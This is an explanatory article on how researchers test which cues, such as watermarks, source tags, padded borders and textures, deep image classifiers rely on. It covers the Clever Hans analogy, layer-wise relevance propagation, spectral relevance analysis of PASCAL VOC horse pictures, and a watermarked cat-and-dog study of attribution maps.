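# How to find out which cues a deep image classifier relies on, from watermarks to texture

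## What it means for an image classifier to use a cue

An image classifier is a computer program that assigns a photograph to one class from a fixed list, such as "teapot" or "kettle". Modern classifiers are deep neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic with millions of adjustable numbers called weights. Engineers collect labelled photographs, and a training procedure adjusts the weights until the program's answers agree with the labels, so nobody has to write rules for telling a teapot from a kettle. The classifier can come to rely on any property of the photographs that helps to predict the label, whether or not that property belongs to the object.

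A *cue* is a property of an image that is correlated with a class. A spout is a cue for "teapot", and so is the watermark of a shop that sells teapots, if many of the collected pictures come from that shop. The watermark is a *non-semantic cue* because it isn't part of what "teapot" means. Its link with the class is a *spurious correlation* because it holds in the collected pictures but not in photos people later take in their kitchens. To find out which cues a network depends on, we have to examine how it computes its answer from the pixels.

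### From pixels to class scores

Much of the research on such cues concerns convolutional networks. Stanford's CS231n course notes, *Convolutional Neural Networks*, explain them with a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels. Each pixel has three numbers, for red, green and blue, so the network's input is 3,072 numbers.

The first layer holds a set of *filters*. A filter is a small block of weights, for example 5 pixels wide, 5 high and 3 colours deep, or 75 weights in total. The network places the filter over one corner of the image, multiplies each weight by the number beneath it, and records the sum of the products plus a constant. It then shifts the filter by a pixel and repeats this across the image. The sums form a new grid, called the filter's activation map or *channel*, with high values wherever the image matches the filter's pattern. Because the network uses the same weights across the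 whole image, a filter that responds to a pattern in one corner also responds to it elsewhere, which is useful for detecting watermarks, whose position can vary.

Twelve filters produce twelve channels. The network then sets negative values to zero, and a pooling step shrinks each map, here from 32 by 32 to 16 by 16. In a deeper network, each further layer of filters takes the previous layer's maps as its input. According to the lecture slides *Image Classification with CNNs* (Li, Adeli and colleagues, 2025), first-layer filters often learn edges at some angle or pairs of opposing colours, while deeper ones tend to respond to larger structures such as eyes and letters. Li, Adeli and colleagues also date the dominance of convolutional networks to roughly 2012 to 2020. Since then, transformers, which cut the image into patches and pass information between them, have taken over much of computer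 vision. They too end in a list of numbers from which the network computes its scores.

That list comes from the *last feature layer*. Many convolutional networks average each channel over all positions at this point, which leaves one number per channel: a₁, a₂ and so on up to aₖ. Each class has its own weights for these numbers, and its raw score, the *logit*, is a weighted sum:

logit = b + w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₖaₖ

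Here b is a constant specific to the class. The network predicts the class with the highest logit, and converting the logits to probabilities doesn't change their order. A channel in the last feature layer can therefore affect the decision only through its weights w, however strongly it responds to the image.

### Representations and abstractions

*DORA* (Bykov, Deb and colleagues, 2022) defines a *representation* as a function f: D → ℝ, which takes an image from the set D of possible inputs and returns one real number. The function covers the whole computation from the pixels up to one neuron, so a neuron deep in the network is a representation, and so is a logit. A channel produces a grid of numbers, but averaging the grid into one number makes the channel a representation too. A layer is a set of representations.

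A representation's *abstraction* is what it responds to across images that differ in other respects. One neuron may give high values for a wheel at any angle, and another for printed letters anywhere in an image. Nobody assigns or names these abstractions during training, so researchers have to infer them, usually from the images that produce the highest values.

Even a logit, which is named after a class, can respond to something other than that class. Bykov and colleagues studied the "Siberian husky" logit of ResNet18, a standard convolutional network, using the validation photographs from ImageNet, a very large collection of labelled photographs on which researchers train and compare classifiers. The highest values came from pictures with several dogs, which belong to the class "dogsled". Images with snow in the background also produced high values, which Bykov and colleagues note as a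 potential spurious correlation. It is only potential because huskies and sleds often appear in snow, so a logit that responded to dogs alone would also have high values for snowy pictures. Telling the two explanations apart would require changing the snow while leaving the dog as it is.

### The horse that could count

Psychologists faced this problem long before neural networks. Hans, a horse in Berlin in the early 1900s, answered questions by tapping his hoof. His owner, Wilhelm von Osten, believed he had taught the horse to read, count and do arithmetic. Beran (2012), in *Did You Ever Hear the One About the Horse that Could Count?*, reports that some leading experts on animal behaviour at first accepted the performance as real cognitive skill.

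In *Clever Hans*, Oskar Pfungst describes a controlled test in which he showed the horse Hans cards with numbers on them and asked him to tap the number. Hans was right in 98% of the 42 tests in which the questioner knew what was on the card, but in only 8% of the 49 tests in which no person present could see it. So the horse could not read numbers, and whatever guided him came from the people around him. Pfungst then fitted Hans with large blinders. Hans was right in 89% of the 56 tests in which he could see the questioner, and in 6% of the 35 in which he certainly could not.

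The signal was the questioner's posture. After posing a problem, the questioner bent forward slightly to watch the hoof, and Hans began to tap. At the right count, the questioner unintentionally jerked their head up very slightly, and Hans stopped. Pfungst confirmed this by giving the signals on purpose. He asked for the sum of 3 and 4 but stayed bent until the count reached 14, and Hans tapped 14. Twenty-six such tests gave similar results.

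The experiment with hidden cards broke the link between the questioner's posture and the right answer. It showed that Hans was not reading, but not what he was using instead. Pfungst found that out with false signals, when he changed only the posture and Hans's answer changed with it. A classifier that gets correct answers from a spurious correlation shows *Clever Hans behaviour*, and auditing such a classifier takes both kinds of experiment.

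### Why a high test score proves little

Engineers normally judge a classifier on test images held back from training. This catches a network that has merely memorised its training images, but not one that relies on a shortcut such as a watermark. Engineers usually create the training and test sets by splitting one large collection at random. Pathak, Gupta and Jain (2026) point out in *Unmasking the Clever Hans effect in AI models* that both sets then contain the same biases, which hide the shortcut.

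Suppose a collection of pictures is half teapots and half kettles, and a shop's watermark appears on 95% of the teapot pictures and 5% of the kettle pictures. A program that ignores the objects and answers "teapot" when it finds the watermark and "kettle" otherwise is right 95% of the time on the training images, and about as often on test images from the same collection. On photographs without watermarks, half of them teapots, it calls everything a kettle and scores 50%. A bigger test set from the same collection would only measure the misleading 95% more precisely. The public exhibitions of the horse Clever Hans had the same flaw, because every questioner knew the answer.

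A test set in which the cue carries no information about the class is the counterpart of the hidden card. Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, built one from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They blended a handwritten digit into the upper left corner of every image. In the skewed version of the training data, the digit matched the class in 15 of 16 images or in 127 of 128. In the clean version, the digits were random. They trained the same networks on each version, tested both on clean images, and measured shortcut learning by how many more errors the network trained on skewed data made.

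They also split the extra errors by layer, by retraining parts of a network on the other version of the data. No single block of layers accounted for the whole effect. Shallow layers contributed mostly by encoding the spurious feature, and deep layers mostly by losing features of the object that would have been useful on clean images. A network trained on watermarked pictures may therefore be worse at recognising the object itself, so cropping out the watermark at test time may not restore its accuracy.

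### In the image, encoded, relied on

When somebody says that a classifier "uses" a watermark, there are three claims the sentence might be making, and each needs its own evidence.

The weakest claim is that the cue is in the images. People can establish this by counting how many teapot pictures and how many kettle pictures carry the watermark. The count shows that a shortcut was available during training, but not whether any particular network uses it.

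A stronger claim is that the network *encodes* the cue, meaning that researchers can tell from its activations whether the cue is present. They can check whether a representation's value differs between images with and without the watermark, or train a *linear probe*, a simple classifier that predicts a property from a whole layer's activations. In both cases, they observe the network without changing it.

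The strongest claim is that the network *relies on* the cue, meaning that its decision changes when only the cue is changed. Only an *intervention test* supports this claim, because it adds, removes or alters the cue, in the image or inside the network, and measures the effect on the output. In a simple example, *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) added a small patch to a fraction of the dog pictures in CIFAR-10 and trained a network on the result. It then tested the network on ships with the patch and dogs without it. Accuracy on both fell as the fraction of patched dogs in training rose. The patch covered the same amount of each ship whatever that fraction was, so hiding part of the ship cannot alone explain the growing drop.

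A classifier can encode a cue without relying on it. Suppose the last feature layer of a teapot-and-kettle classifier has three neurons. The first responds to china spouts, the second to metal bodies and the third to the shop's watermark. The teapot logit is 2 times the first value, the kettle logit is 2 times the second, and both classes give the third a weight of 0. A photograph of a kettle produces the values 0.4, 0.8 and 0.1, so the logits are 0.8 for teapot and 1.6 for kettle, and the output is "kettle". Pasting the watermark onto the photograph raises the third value from 0.1 to 0.9, so the network encodes the watermark, and anyone who inspects that neuron will find that it detects it. But the logits are still 0.8 and 1.6, so the network does not rely on the watermark.

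Changing one weight can let the watermark change the decision. If the teapot class gives the third neuron a weight of 1.5, the teapot logit for the plain photograph is 0.95, still below the kettle logit of 1.6. Adding the watermark raises the teapot logit to 2.15, and the network's classification changes from kettle to teapot. The neuron's activations are the same in both networks, so studying them can't distinguish the two. If both classes gave the neuron the same weight, the watermark would raise both logits equally and leave the decision unchanged, so checking that one logit moved is not enough.

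Real networks show the same gap. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained a vision transformer to count black squares and rectangles in artificial images. A vision transformer keeps a list of numbers for each image patch and another list, the summary token, for the whole image. They fitted linear probes to read the count from these lists, and copied lists from one image's run into another's to see whether the network's answer changed. In the final layers, a probe could read the count from the object patches with over 90% accuracy, yet replacing those patches' lists did not change the answer. For the very last layer this is true by design, because a standard vision transformer computes its scores from the summary token alone. But the summary token showed a gap too. Probes could read the count from it by the middle layers, while replacing it changed the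 answer only in the final layers.

They also found the reverse. In the middle layers, a probe could find only weak traces of the count in the object patches, yet replacing those patches still changed the answer. These results come from one small network on a toy task where the count was the required output, so they do not show how often networks encode spurious cues without using them. They do show that a probe alone cannot establish whether a network relies on a cue. A network that relies on a cue must carry some information about it somewhere, but a given probe at a given layer can miss it.

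Researchers on language models came to the same view earlier. *Amnesic probing*, which Elazar and colleagues published in 2021, removes the directions in a model's activations that reveal a property and measures how the model's behaviour changes. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) reports their conclusion that a conventional probe's accuracy does not correlate with how much the property matters to the task. As a control, Elazar and colleagues also removed the same number of directions at random, because cutting anything out of a network may disturb its output. This control is worth using for image classifiers too.

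Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, describe intervention as the field's usual way of checking an explanation. Their example is a language model asked to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. A diagram of the model's internal features suggested that a "Texas" feature led to the answer "Austin". In their account, this remained a hypothesis until the experimenters replaced the "Texas" feature with one for California and the model answered "Sacramento".

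For most purposes, encoding a cue is not a fault in itself. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) give the example of a program that screens job applications, which may represent the applicant's gender but should not base its decision on it. They train models with a penalty on how strongly the output responds to an unwanted concept. In one test on bird photographs, the background matches the class perfectly, so the labels alone give a network no reason to use the bird rather than the background. With the penalty, accuracy reached its ceiling even on the worst-affected group of pictures. Across most of their experiments, a newly fitted linear probe could still detect the penalised concept in the activations. Encoding still matters because a later user may attach new class weights to the same features, and a watermark neuron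 that had no effect on the output can then gain one.

### Measuring encoding with the AUC

Researchers often use the *AUC*, short for "area under the curve", to measure how well a representation encodes a cue. It is the chance that a randomly chosen image with the cue scores higher than a randomly chosen image without it. A value of 1 means every image with the cue scores above every image without it, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

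It is easy to work out by hand for a few images. Say a neuron gives two watermarked images the scores 0.9 and 0.4, and two plain images 0.5 and 0.1. Pair each watermarked image with each plain one:

- 0.9 against 0.5: correct order
- 0.9 against 0.1: correct order
- 0.4 against 0.5: wrong order
- 0.4 against 0.1: correct order

Three of the four pairs are in the right order, so the AUC is 0.75. A tie would count as half a correct pair. The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so multiplying them all by ten wouldn't change it, and we can compare neurons whose activations have quite different scales. An AUC far below 0.5 is also informative, because it means the neuron's activation drops when the watermark appears.

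The AUC depends heavily on the choice of images. If all the watermarked pictures show teapots and all the plain ones show kettles, a neuron that responds to spouts gets a high AUC for watermarks even if it doesn't respond to watermarks at all. Using each photograph twice, with and without the watermark, avoids this problem. Even then, a perfect AUC supports only the claim that the neuron encodes the watermark. The third neuron in the teapot example would have an AUC of 1 in both versions of the network.

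### Artefacts and backdoors

A cue can get into the training data by accident or by design. In *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, Anders, Weber and colleagues (2020) distinguish naturally occurring artefacts from *backdoors*, which an attacker plants so that a trigger of his choosing controls the network's output. They illustrate the difference with handwritten digits, most of them white and some blue. In the artefact version, blue digits occur in only one class and are correctly labelled, so shape and colour both predict the label. To plant a backdoor, the attacker colours digits from all the *other* classes blue and relabels them as his target class. Their shapes now contradict their labels, so only the colour predicts the label.

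A network trained with a backdoor therefore learns to let the cue override the object, while an artefact usually works alongside the object and, as Anders and colleagues argue, has a much weaker influence. That makes artefacts harder to detect. A search for outliers can find a relabelled digit because it looks unlike the other images in its new class, but a watermarked teapot is still a good picture of a teapot. Whether the watermark counts as a fault depends on what people expect the classifier to do, since a program for sorting pictures by shop should use it.

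Experimenters also often plant cues on purpose, such as the digits in the corners of the CIFAR-10 images. Because they leave the labels correct, a planted cue imitates a natural artefact, but the experimenters know exactly where it is.

The first cases below cover cues in the pixels, starting with a source tag on horse photographs. The next cases cover neurons and directions inside the network that respond to watermarks, followed by cases on texture, medical images and written text. The last cases cover attempts to remove a cue from a trained network.

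## The source tag on horse photographs in PASCAL VOC

The best-known case of Clever Hans behaviour in image classification involves a copyright notice on horse photographs. The photographs belong to PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 pictures that researchers used for years to compare classifiers. Each picture is labelled with one or more of 20 classes, such as "horse", "car" and "aeroplane". About a fifth of the horse pictures carry the notice, or *source tag*, from the same horse-themed website, at the bottom or in the lower left corner.

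Bach, Montavon and colleagues (2015), in *Analyzing Classifiers*, first reported that a classifier was using the tag. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, returned to the case with more tests and a method for searching a whole collection for such cues. (The two lead authors are the same person, since Sebastian Bach later published as Sebastian Lapuschkin.)

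Both papers compare a deep neural network with a *Fisher vector classifier*, an older kind of model that is not a deep network. The Fisher vector classifier relied on the tag, while the deep network based its "horse" score on the horse and rider.

### Two classifiers with nearly the same score

A Fisher vector classifier converts a picture to greyscale and covers it with thousands of small overlapping patches. For each patch, it computes a list of numbers that summarises the edges. It compares these lists with 256 typical patterns learned from the training images and records how the patches deviate from each pattern on average. It does this for the whole picture, for each of three strips and for each of four quarters. The result is the Fisher vector, a list of roughly 330,000 numbers. For each class, the classifier then computes a separate weighted sum of these numbers, much like a logit,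 and predicts that the class is present if the sum is positive.

The deep network was a convolutional network already trained to classify ImageNet photographs. Lapuschkin and colleagues fine-tuned it (trained it further) on PASCAL VOC 2012, a later edition of the collection. The two models therefore learned the same 20 classes from similar but not identical pictures.

The researchers compared the models on the 2007 test images by *average precision*, which is high for a class when the images that contain it rank above the others by the model's score. Averaged over the 20 classes, the network reached 72.12% and the Fisher vector classifier 59.99%. The gap was wider for "sheep" (74.04% against 49.58%) but almost vanished for "horse" (81.60% against 80.45%), so these results gave little reason to prefer either model for detecting horses.

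### Layer-wise relevance propagation

To explain the scores, both papers used *layer-wise relevance propagation* (LRP), introduced in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015). LRP produces an *attribution map*, which gives each pixel a score for how much it contributed to one output. Researchers usually draw it as a heat map.

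LRP treats the output score f(x), for example the "horse" score of one picture, as a quantity to divide among the pixels. The pixels' shares, called *relevances*, must add up to the score:

f(x) = R₁ + R₂ + … + R_d

Positive relevance means that the pixel counted as evidence for the class, and negative relevance means that it counted as evidence against the class. The calculation starts at the output and works back one layer at a time. The total relevance stays the same at every layer, which is called *conservation*.

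At each step, a neuron passes its relevance back to its inputs in proportion to what they contributed. If zᵢⱼ is the contribution of neuron i to neuron j, which is the activation of i times the weight of the connection, then the relevance of neuron i is

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / Σₕ zₕⱼ) · Rⱼ

The inner sum runs over all inputs of neuron j, and the outer sum over all neurons that i feeds into.

Suppose a neuron has two inputs that contribute 3 and 1, and it receives a relevance of 8 from the layers above. The first input supplied three quarters of the total, so it receives 6, and the second receives 2. If the first input also feeds another neuron and receives 1 from there, its total relevance is 7.

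Contributions can also be negative. With 3 and −1, the total is 2, so the inputs receive 8 × 3/2 = 12 and 8 × (−1/2) = −4. These still add up to 8, and the input with the negative share is the one that lowered the neuron's activation. Contributions that nearly cancel are a problem because they make the shares very large. With 3 and −2.9, the total is only 0.1, and the inputs receive 240 and −232.

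Several variants of the rule avoid such extremes. The ε-rule moves the denominator away from zero by a constant, but loses some relevance. The αβ-rule divides relevance among positive and negative contributions separately. With the settings that Lapuschkin and colleagues chose for the deep network, contributions of 3 and −1 receive relevance of 16 and −8, whereas the basic rule gives them 12 and −4.

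Both pairs add up to 8, so conservation alone does not determine the map. The original LRP paper gives a more extreme example, a rule that ignores the signs of the contributions. Applied to 3 and −1, that rule would assign 6 and 2. These also add up to 8, but the second input now appears to have raised an output that it lowered. Whether an LRP map describes the classifier well therefore has to be tested.

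Bach and colleagues examined this for the Fisher vector classifier, which required adapting LRP. They carried relevance back from the weighted sum to the patches and spread each patch's share evenly over its pixels, which makes the maps coarser than the network's. They tested the maps by replacing image regions with random content, starting with the most relevant, and measuring how quickly the score fell. It fell faster than when they replaced regions in random order. The ε-rule gave the best maps by this test, even though it does not conserve relevance.

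### From the heat map to the scissors

For a tagged horse picture, the network's heat map showed relevance on the horse and rider, while the Fisher vector classifier's showed most of it in the lower left corner. Maps averaged over many horse pictures differed in the same way, with the network's relevance around the centre and the classifier's along the bottom and in the lower left corner. The researchers noticed how many of the horse pictures had a tag there only when they went back to the photographs. As far as they knew, nobody had reported it in years of work with the collection.

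Counting the tags showed that the cue was in the images, and the maps suggested that one model used it. But each map is calculated from a single unchanged picture, and *Feature salience* (2026) has since used watermarked pictures of cats and dogs to challenge this way of reading maps. The researchers needed intervention tests to establish that the model relied on the tag.

Lapuschkin and colleagues ran such tests in both directions. When they edited the tag out of a horse picture, the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised a horse. The relevance in the tag's corner disappeared, and the rest of the classifier's relevance map stayed the same. The deep network's score and map hardly changed.

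They then pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car on a green meadow, in which the classifier had correctly found no horse. With the tag added, the classifier detected a horse, and the paper describes its prediction as changing from "car" to "horse". The meadow cannot explain the change because it was the same with and without the tag, though it may have brought the score closer to the threshold, since grass is a common background for horses. Pfungst tested the horse Hans in a similar way, by giving him false signals.

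The paper illustrates these edits with individual pictures and gives no average effect over all tagged horses. The researchers also compared test pictures that had the tag with those that did not. The Fisher vector classifier found a considerably larger share of the tagged horses than of the untagged ones, while the network did about equally well on both. This comparison covers more pictures than the edits do, but it is weaker evidence that a classifier relies on the tag, because the tagged pictures come from one website and may also differ from the others in pose, size or lighting.

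A later experiment illustrates why a heat map cannot replace such tests: a strong signal for a cue doesn't show how many decisions depend on it. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) describes classifiers trained to tell horses from zebras, with a watermark planted at different rates as a shortcut to "zebra". At a rate of 25%, the watermark already ranked about 2.3 on average among twelve image segments, by an LRP score, but adding it to the test images changed accuracy by only 3.6%. At the highest rate, the average rank improved only to about 1.5, but the change in accuracy grew to 50% because the model had learned nothing except the watermark.

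### How the story changed in the retelling

Many later accounts don't say which model relied on the tag. Fraunhofer HHI's *Spectral Relevance Analysis*, a web page from the institute where Lapuschkin works, mentions only a "state-of-the-art machine learning model". Bernstein Network (2019) described an AI system that had won several international competitions. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, list the tag as an example of a shortcut in a passage on deep networks and do not mention the Fisher vector classifier. A reader of any of these could easily conclude that the model was a deep network. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps* also overstates how common the watermark is, putting it in about 20% of the collection's images, when that figure applies to the horse images.

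Lapuschkin and colleagues attribute the difference between the two models to how each was built and trained. The Fisher vector has a separate block of numbers for each part of the picture. A notice that always appears near the lower left corner therefore affects the same numbers each time, and those numbers can get large weights in the weighted sum. PASCAL VOC is also small and not very varied, so the training data included few pictures in which relying on the notice would fail.

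The network started with features learned on the much larger ImageNet, whose classes include "zebra" and "sorrel", a chestnut horse, so fine-tuning could build on features that already responded to horse-like animals. Resolution may have mattered too. The network worked on crops of 227 by 227 pixels, while the Fisher vector classifier received images up to 480 pixels long. Bach and colleagues suggest that low resolution made the wool of sheep harder for the network to detect, and it might have the same effect on small print.

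These explanations are plausible, but neither paper tests them against each other. One could, for example, train the same network on PASCAL VOC from scratch and see whether it picks up the tag. The edits also do not show whether the fine-tuned network encodes the tag without relying on it.

The Fisher vector classifier also relied on surroundings for classes other than "horse". For "boat", most of the relevance lay on the water, and people or boats that blocked the view of the water counted as evidence against the class. The classifier labelled a picture of a shipwreck on land "aeroplane", while for the network the outline of the wreck still counted as evidence for "boat". The picture is a useful test because it shows a boat without its usual background, although a wreck also looks different from an intact boat.

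### Grouping the heat maps of a whole class

The researchers found the tag by looking at heat maps one at a time. This takes too long for thousands of pictures, and a cue that appears in only some images of one class is easy to miss. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore developed *spectral relevance analysis*, or SpRAy, which sorts the heat maps of a class into groups. It has four steps:

1. Compute an LRP map for every image of the class.
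2. Shrink the maps to the same small size. The researchers added up the relevance within the cells of a 20 by 20 grid, and grids from 5 by 5 to 50 by 50 gave similar results.
3. Link each map to the few maps most similar to it, and use the links to divide the maps into clusters.
4. Estimate the number of well-separated clusters from the *eigenvalues* of the table of links, which are numbers that describe how the maps hang together.

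To illustrate the last step, suppose there are four maps, with one link between maps 1 and 2 and another between maps 3 and 4. SpRAy stores the links in a table W, with a 1 for each linked pair and a 0 everywhere else. A second table, D, has each map's number of links on its diagonal. The difference L = D − W is called the *graph Laplacian*, and its eigenvalues here are 0, 0, 2 and 2. The number of zeros always equals the number of groups with no links between them, in this case two.

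Real heat maps rarely separate so cleanly. If a weak link with a strength of 0.1 joins maps 2 and 3, the eigenvalues become approximately 0, 0.1, 2 and 2.1. Only one is zero, but the jump from 0.1 to 2, called an *eigengap*, still indicates two groups. When groups overlap heavily, the gap disappears and the eigenvalues no longer indicate the number of groups. Lapuschkin and colleagues used a normalised version of L, which makes classes with different numbers of images comparable.

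For "horse", the Fisher vector classifier's maps had clear gaps after the third and fourth eigenvalues. When the researchers inspected the clusters, they identified four strategies:

- detecting a horse and rider
- detecting the source tag in portrait-format pictures
- detecting wooden hurdles and other surroundings typical of riding competitions
- detecting the source tag in landscape-format pictures

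Two of the four clusters concern the same tag, so the number of clusters is not the number of cues. The tag probably produced two clusters because shrinking tall and wide pictures to the same square grid moves and distorts the tagged corner differently.

The researchers ran the same analysis on the photographs and on the network's heat maps. In both cases the largest gap came after the first eigenvalue, which indicates a single connected group. The photographs clustered by colour and composition because the tag covers too few pixels to make two pictures look alike. The tag stood out only in the heat maps of a model that assigned most of the relevance to those pixels.

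The researchers inferred the four strategies from relevance maps and tested only the tag by editing pictures. Both models found more of the horses in pictures with hurdles, but the Fisher vector classifier's relevance lay on the hurdle, while the network's lay on the horse and the rider's knees. Horses photographed from the front in mid-jump also look tall and narrow, which could explain the network's result. Editing out the hurdles, as the researchers did with the tag, would have tested directly whether either model relied on them.

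A person still has to decide whether an unusual cluster found by SpRAy reflects a valid strategy or a spurious one, as *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (2025) points out. That can require expert knowledge when the pictures are medical, as in *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification* (2025), which applies SpRAy to brain scans. Researchers have also extended the method to ImageNet, where it helped to find more artefacts, and to the relevance of neurons in inner layers. Using inner layers can separate cues that overlap in the picture, such as a colour cast and a background texture.

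Delzer and Bender tested how well SpRAy can label the images that contain a cue, so that other methods can use the labels to correct the model. SpRAy struggled with complex features and with severe imbalance, where very few images have the cue without the class or the class without the cue. These conditions are hard for a clustering method because a handful of exceptions may not form a visible cluster.

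### The padded borders of aeroplane pictures

SpRAy's most surprising result was a small cluster of "aeroplane" pictures in which the deep network's relevance lay along the top and bottom edges. Lapuschkin and colleagues had compared the eigenvalues for all 20 classes, and the network's "aeroplane" maps stood out because their eigenvalues had several large gaps. The researchers had missed the pattern earlier, when they looked through heat maps for every class by hand.

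Preprocessing added the edges to the original photographs. The network accepts only square inputs, so the researchers shrank each picture until its longer side measured 256 pixels, then filled the missing area by repeating the pixels at the border. This added a strip to the top and bottom of each landscape-format picture. The strips were usually smooth and blue for an aeroplane in flight, but for a street scene they were smears of whatever was at the edge, so the padding created a cue that was correlated with the class.

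To test whether the cue affected the output, the researchers made the same test pictures square in other ways. They mirrored the image content into the strips, cropped the picture to a square, or filled the strips with sky blue, a random uniform colour or random noise. On the aeroplane pictures, every alternative lowered the average "aeroplane" score compared with repeated border pixels, and noise lowered it most.

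These drops are ambiguous on their own. The network had seen only repeated border pixels during fine-tuning, so any other border was unfamiliar, which might itself have lowered the score. Cropping also removes part of the scene and enlarges what remains.

The pictures *without* aeroplanes provide better evidence. Filling their strips with a suitable uniform colour raised the "aeroplane" score, while mirroring, cropping and noise lowered it. If unfamiliar borders merely confused the network, there would be no obvious reason for a smooth blue border to raise the score. The increase was also larger for the roughly 3,800 landscape-format pictures, with strips at the top and bottom, than for the roughly 900 portrait-format ones, with strips at the sides. This matches the heat maps, where relevance was strongest along the top and bottom. The researchers suggest that a camera pointed at the sky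 leaves out rooftops and other objects near the ground, so the upper and lower edges are especially likely to be empty.

These tests show that the border influenced the score, but not how often it determined the answer, because the paper does not report how many pictures changed from "no aeroplane" to "aeroplane". Lapuschkin and colleagues conclude that the network did not depend mainly on the padding. Relatively little of the relevance for "aeroplane" lay outside the boxes that annotators had drawn around the objects, and the relevance on the aeroplanes stayed almost the same when noise replaced the strips.

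They nevertheless warn that a camera system using this network could report aeroplanes when pointed at an empty sky. An ordinary test would not reveal the problem, because engineers normally prepare test pictures with the same padding as the training pictures. The network's average precision for "aeroplane" was 88.08%, the second highest of any class.

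## Whether attribution maps show what was learned: a test with watermarked cats and dogs

In the horse study, heat maps led researchers to the source tag, and edited pictures then confirmed that the Fisher vector classifier relied on it. But the maps might have marked the tag even for a classifier that had learned nothing from it. In *Feature salience* (February 2026), Clark, Oliveira and colleagues tested this by adding a watermark to photographs of cats and dogs in different proportions, so that some networks could use it as a shortcut and others could not. Five attribution methods marked the watermark for all the networks, and most strongly for those that had never seen it in training.

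Clark and colleagues conclude that such maps mainly reflect *salience*, how much a part of the picture stands out, for example through brightness or sharp edges. Their results show that a mark on a heat map is poor evidence of a learned shortcut. It is less clear that marking the watermark was an error, because a network can respond to something it never learned about.

### Three versions of the same photographs

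The researchers collected 4,800 pictures of cats and 4,800 of dogs and shrank each to 128 by 128 pixels. Their watermark was a light, translucent logo with a line of text near the top of the picture. It covered 1,983 of the 16,384 pixels. They made three versions of the collection:

- *confounded*: 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats have the watermark
- *balanced*: half of the dogs and half of the cats have it
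- *no watermark*: none of the pictures has it

Statisticians call a link between two things confounded when it comes from a common cause, such as a photographer who watermarks all his pictures and mostly photographs dogs.

For each version, the researchers trained 25 small convolutional networks, using five random splits of the pictures and five sets of random starting weights. They tested every network on held-out pictures from all three versions. The AUC measures how well a network's "dog" score separates dogs from cats.

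| Training pictures | Tested on confounded | Tested on balanced | Tested without watermarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confounded | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Balanced | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| No watermark | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

The confounded networks relied on the watermark, since their AUC fell from 0.92 to 0.79 once the watermark no longer predicted the class. They also used the animals, because a rule based only on the watermark would have an AUC of 0.80 on the confounded pictures and 0.50 on the balanced ones.

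On pictures without watermarks, the confounded networks scored 0.86, compared with 0.90 for networks trained on such pictures. No watermark could have misled them here, so they had probably learned less about the animals themselves, much as Tsoy and Konstantinov found with planted digits. The balanced networks scored about 0.89 on every version, so the watermark hardly affected their accuracy. A map of what a network has learned should therefore look different for confounded and balanced networks.

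### How much importance the watermark received

Two of the five methods were the ε and αβ variants of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), the method from the horse study. *Integrated Gradients* goes from a black picture to the real one in small steps and adds up how strongly the output responds to each pixel on the way. *Gradient SHAP* averages a similar calculation over randomly varied pictures. *Deconvolution* runs the network's layers in reverse and passes back only positive signals.

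For comparison, the researchers used a Laplace filter, a simple edge detector that does not use the network. For each pixel, it adds the values of the four neighbouring pixels and subtracts four times the pixel's own value. The result is 0 if all five pixels have a value of 0.5, and 0.4 if one neighbour has a value of 0.9 instead.

They measured the *relative importance on the watermark* by dividing the average absolute score of the watermark's pixels by the average absolute score of all pixels in the picture. A value of 1 means the watermark's pixels are, on average, no more important than the others. The watermark covers about 12% of the picture, so a value of 2 means it receives about 24% of the total importance.

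The researchers prepared every test picture both with and without the watermark and measured the same pixels each time. For cats, the two LRP variants gave these averages:

| Training pictures | LRP-ε, with watermark | LRP-ε, without | LRP-αβ, with watermark | LRP-αβ, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confounded | 1.97 | 1.17 | 2.11 | 1.01 |
| Balanced | 1.76 | 1.08 | 1.77 | 0.99 |
| No watermark | 2.32 | 1.19 | 3.18 | 1.13 |

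Values for the watermarked pictures were slightly lower for dogs. Integrated Gradients and Gradient SHAP gave results similar to LRP-ε's, while Deconvolution showed a smaller rise. The edge filter, which doesn't use a network, gave 1.79 with the watermark and 1.07 without. Results were similar when the researchers put the watermark in a random place in each picture.

The presence of the watermark explained 45 to 67% of the variance in relative importance, depending on the method. The difference between confounded and balanced training explained only 2 to 3%.

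That second figure understates how informative the maps are. It is a share of the variation across all test pictures, with and without the watermark, and adding the watermark causes most of that variation. Among the watermarked cats alone, whether training was confounded or balanced explains roughly 20% of the variance for LRP-αβ and 10% for Integrated Gradients, judging by the paper's means and standard errors. On average, all five methods gave the watermark more importance after confounded training.

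However, someone auditing a classifier usually has only one network, without a matching balanced network to compare it with. A value of 2.11 would not tell them much, because a network that does not rely on the watermark can produce 1.77 and one trained without it can produce 3.18. Novelty may explain why the last figure is so high, but it cannot explain the whole pattern, because the watermark was on half of the balanced networks' training pictures and still received well above average importance.

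Clark and colleagues also looked at the pictures without a watermark. For a confounded network, a missing watermark is evidence for "cat", but the maps did not mark the spot where the watermark would have been. This is weaker evidence against the maps than it seems, because a network can have a constant bias toward "cat" that the watermark outweighs when it appears. That constant doesn't belong to any pixel, so a map cannot show it.

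### Inverted colours and changed lightness

In these experiments, a pixel value of 1 normally means the brightest colour and 0 the darkest. The researchers reversed this scale and trained the networks again. The pictures contained the same information as before, and the AUC values hardly changed.

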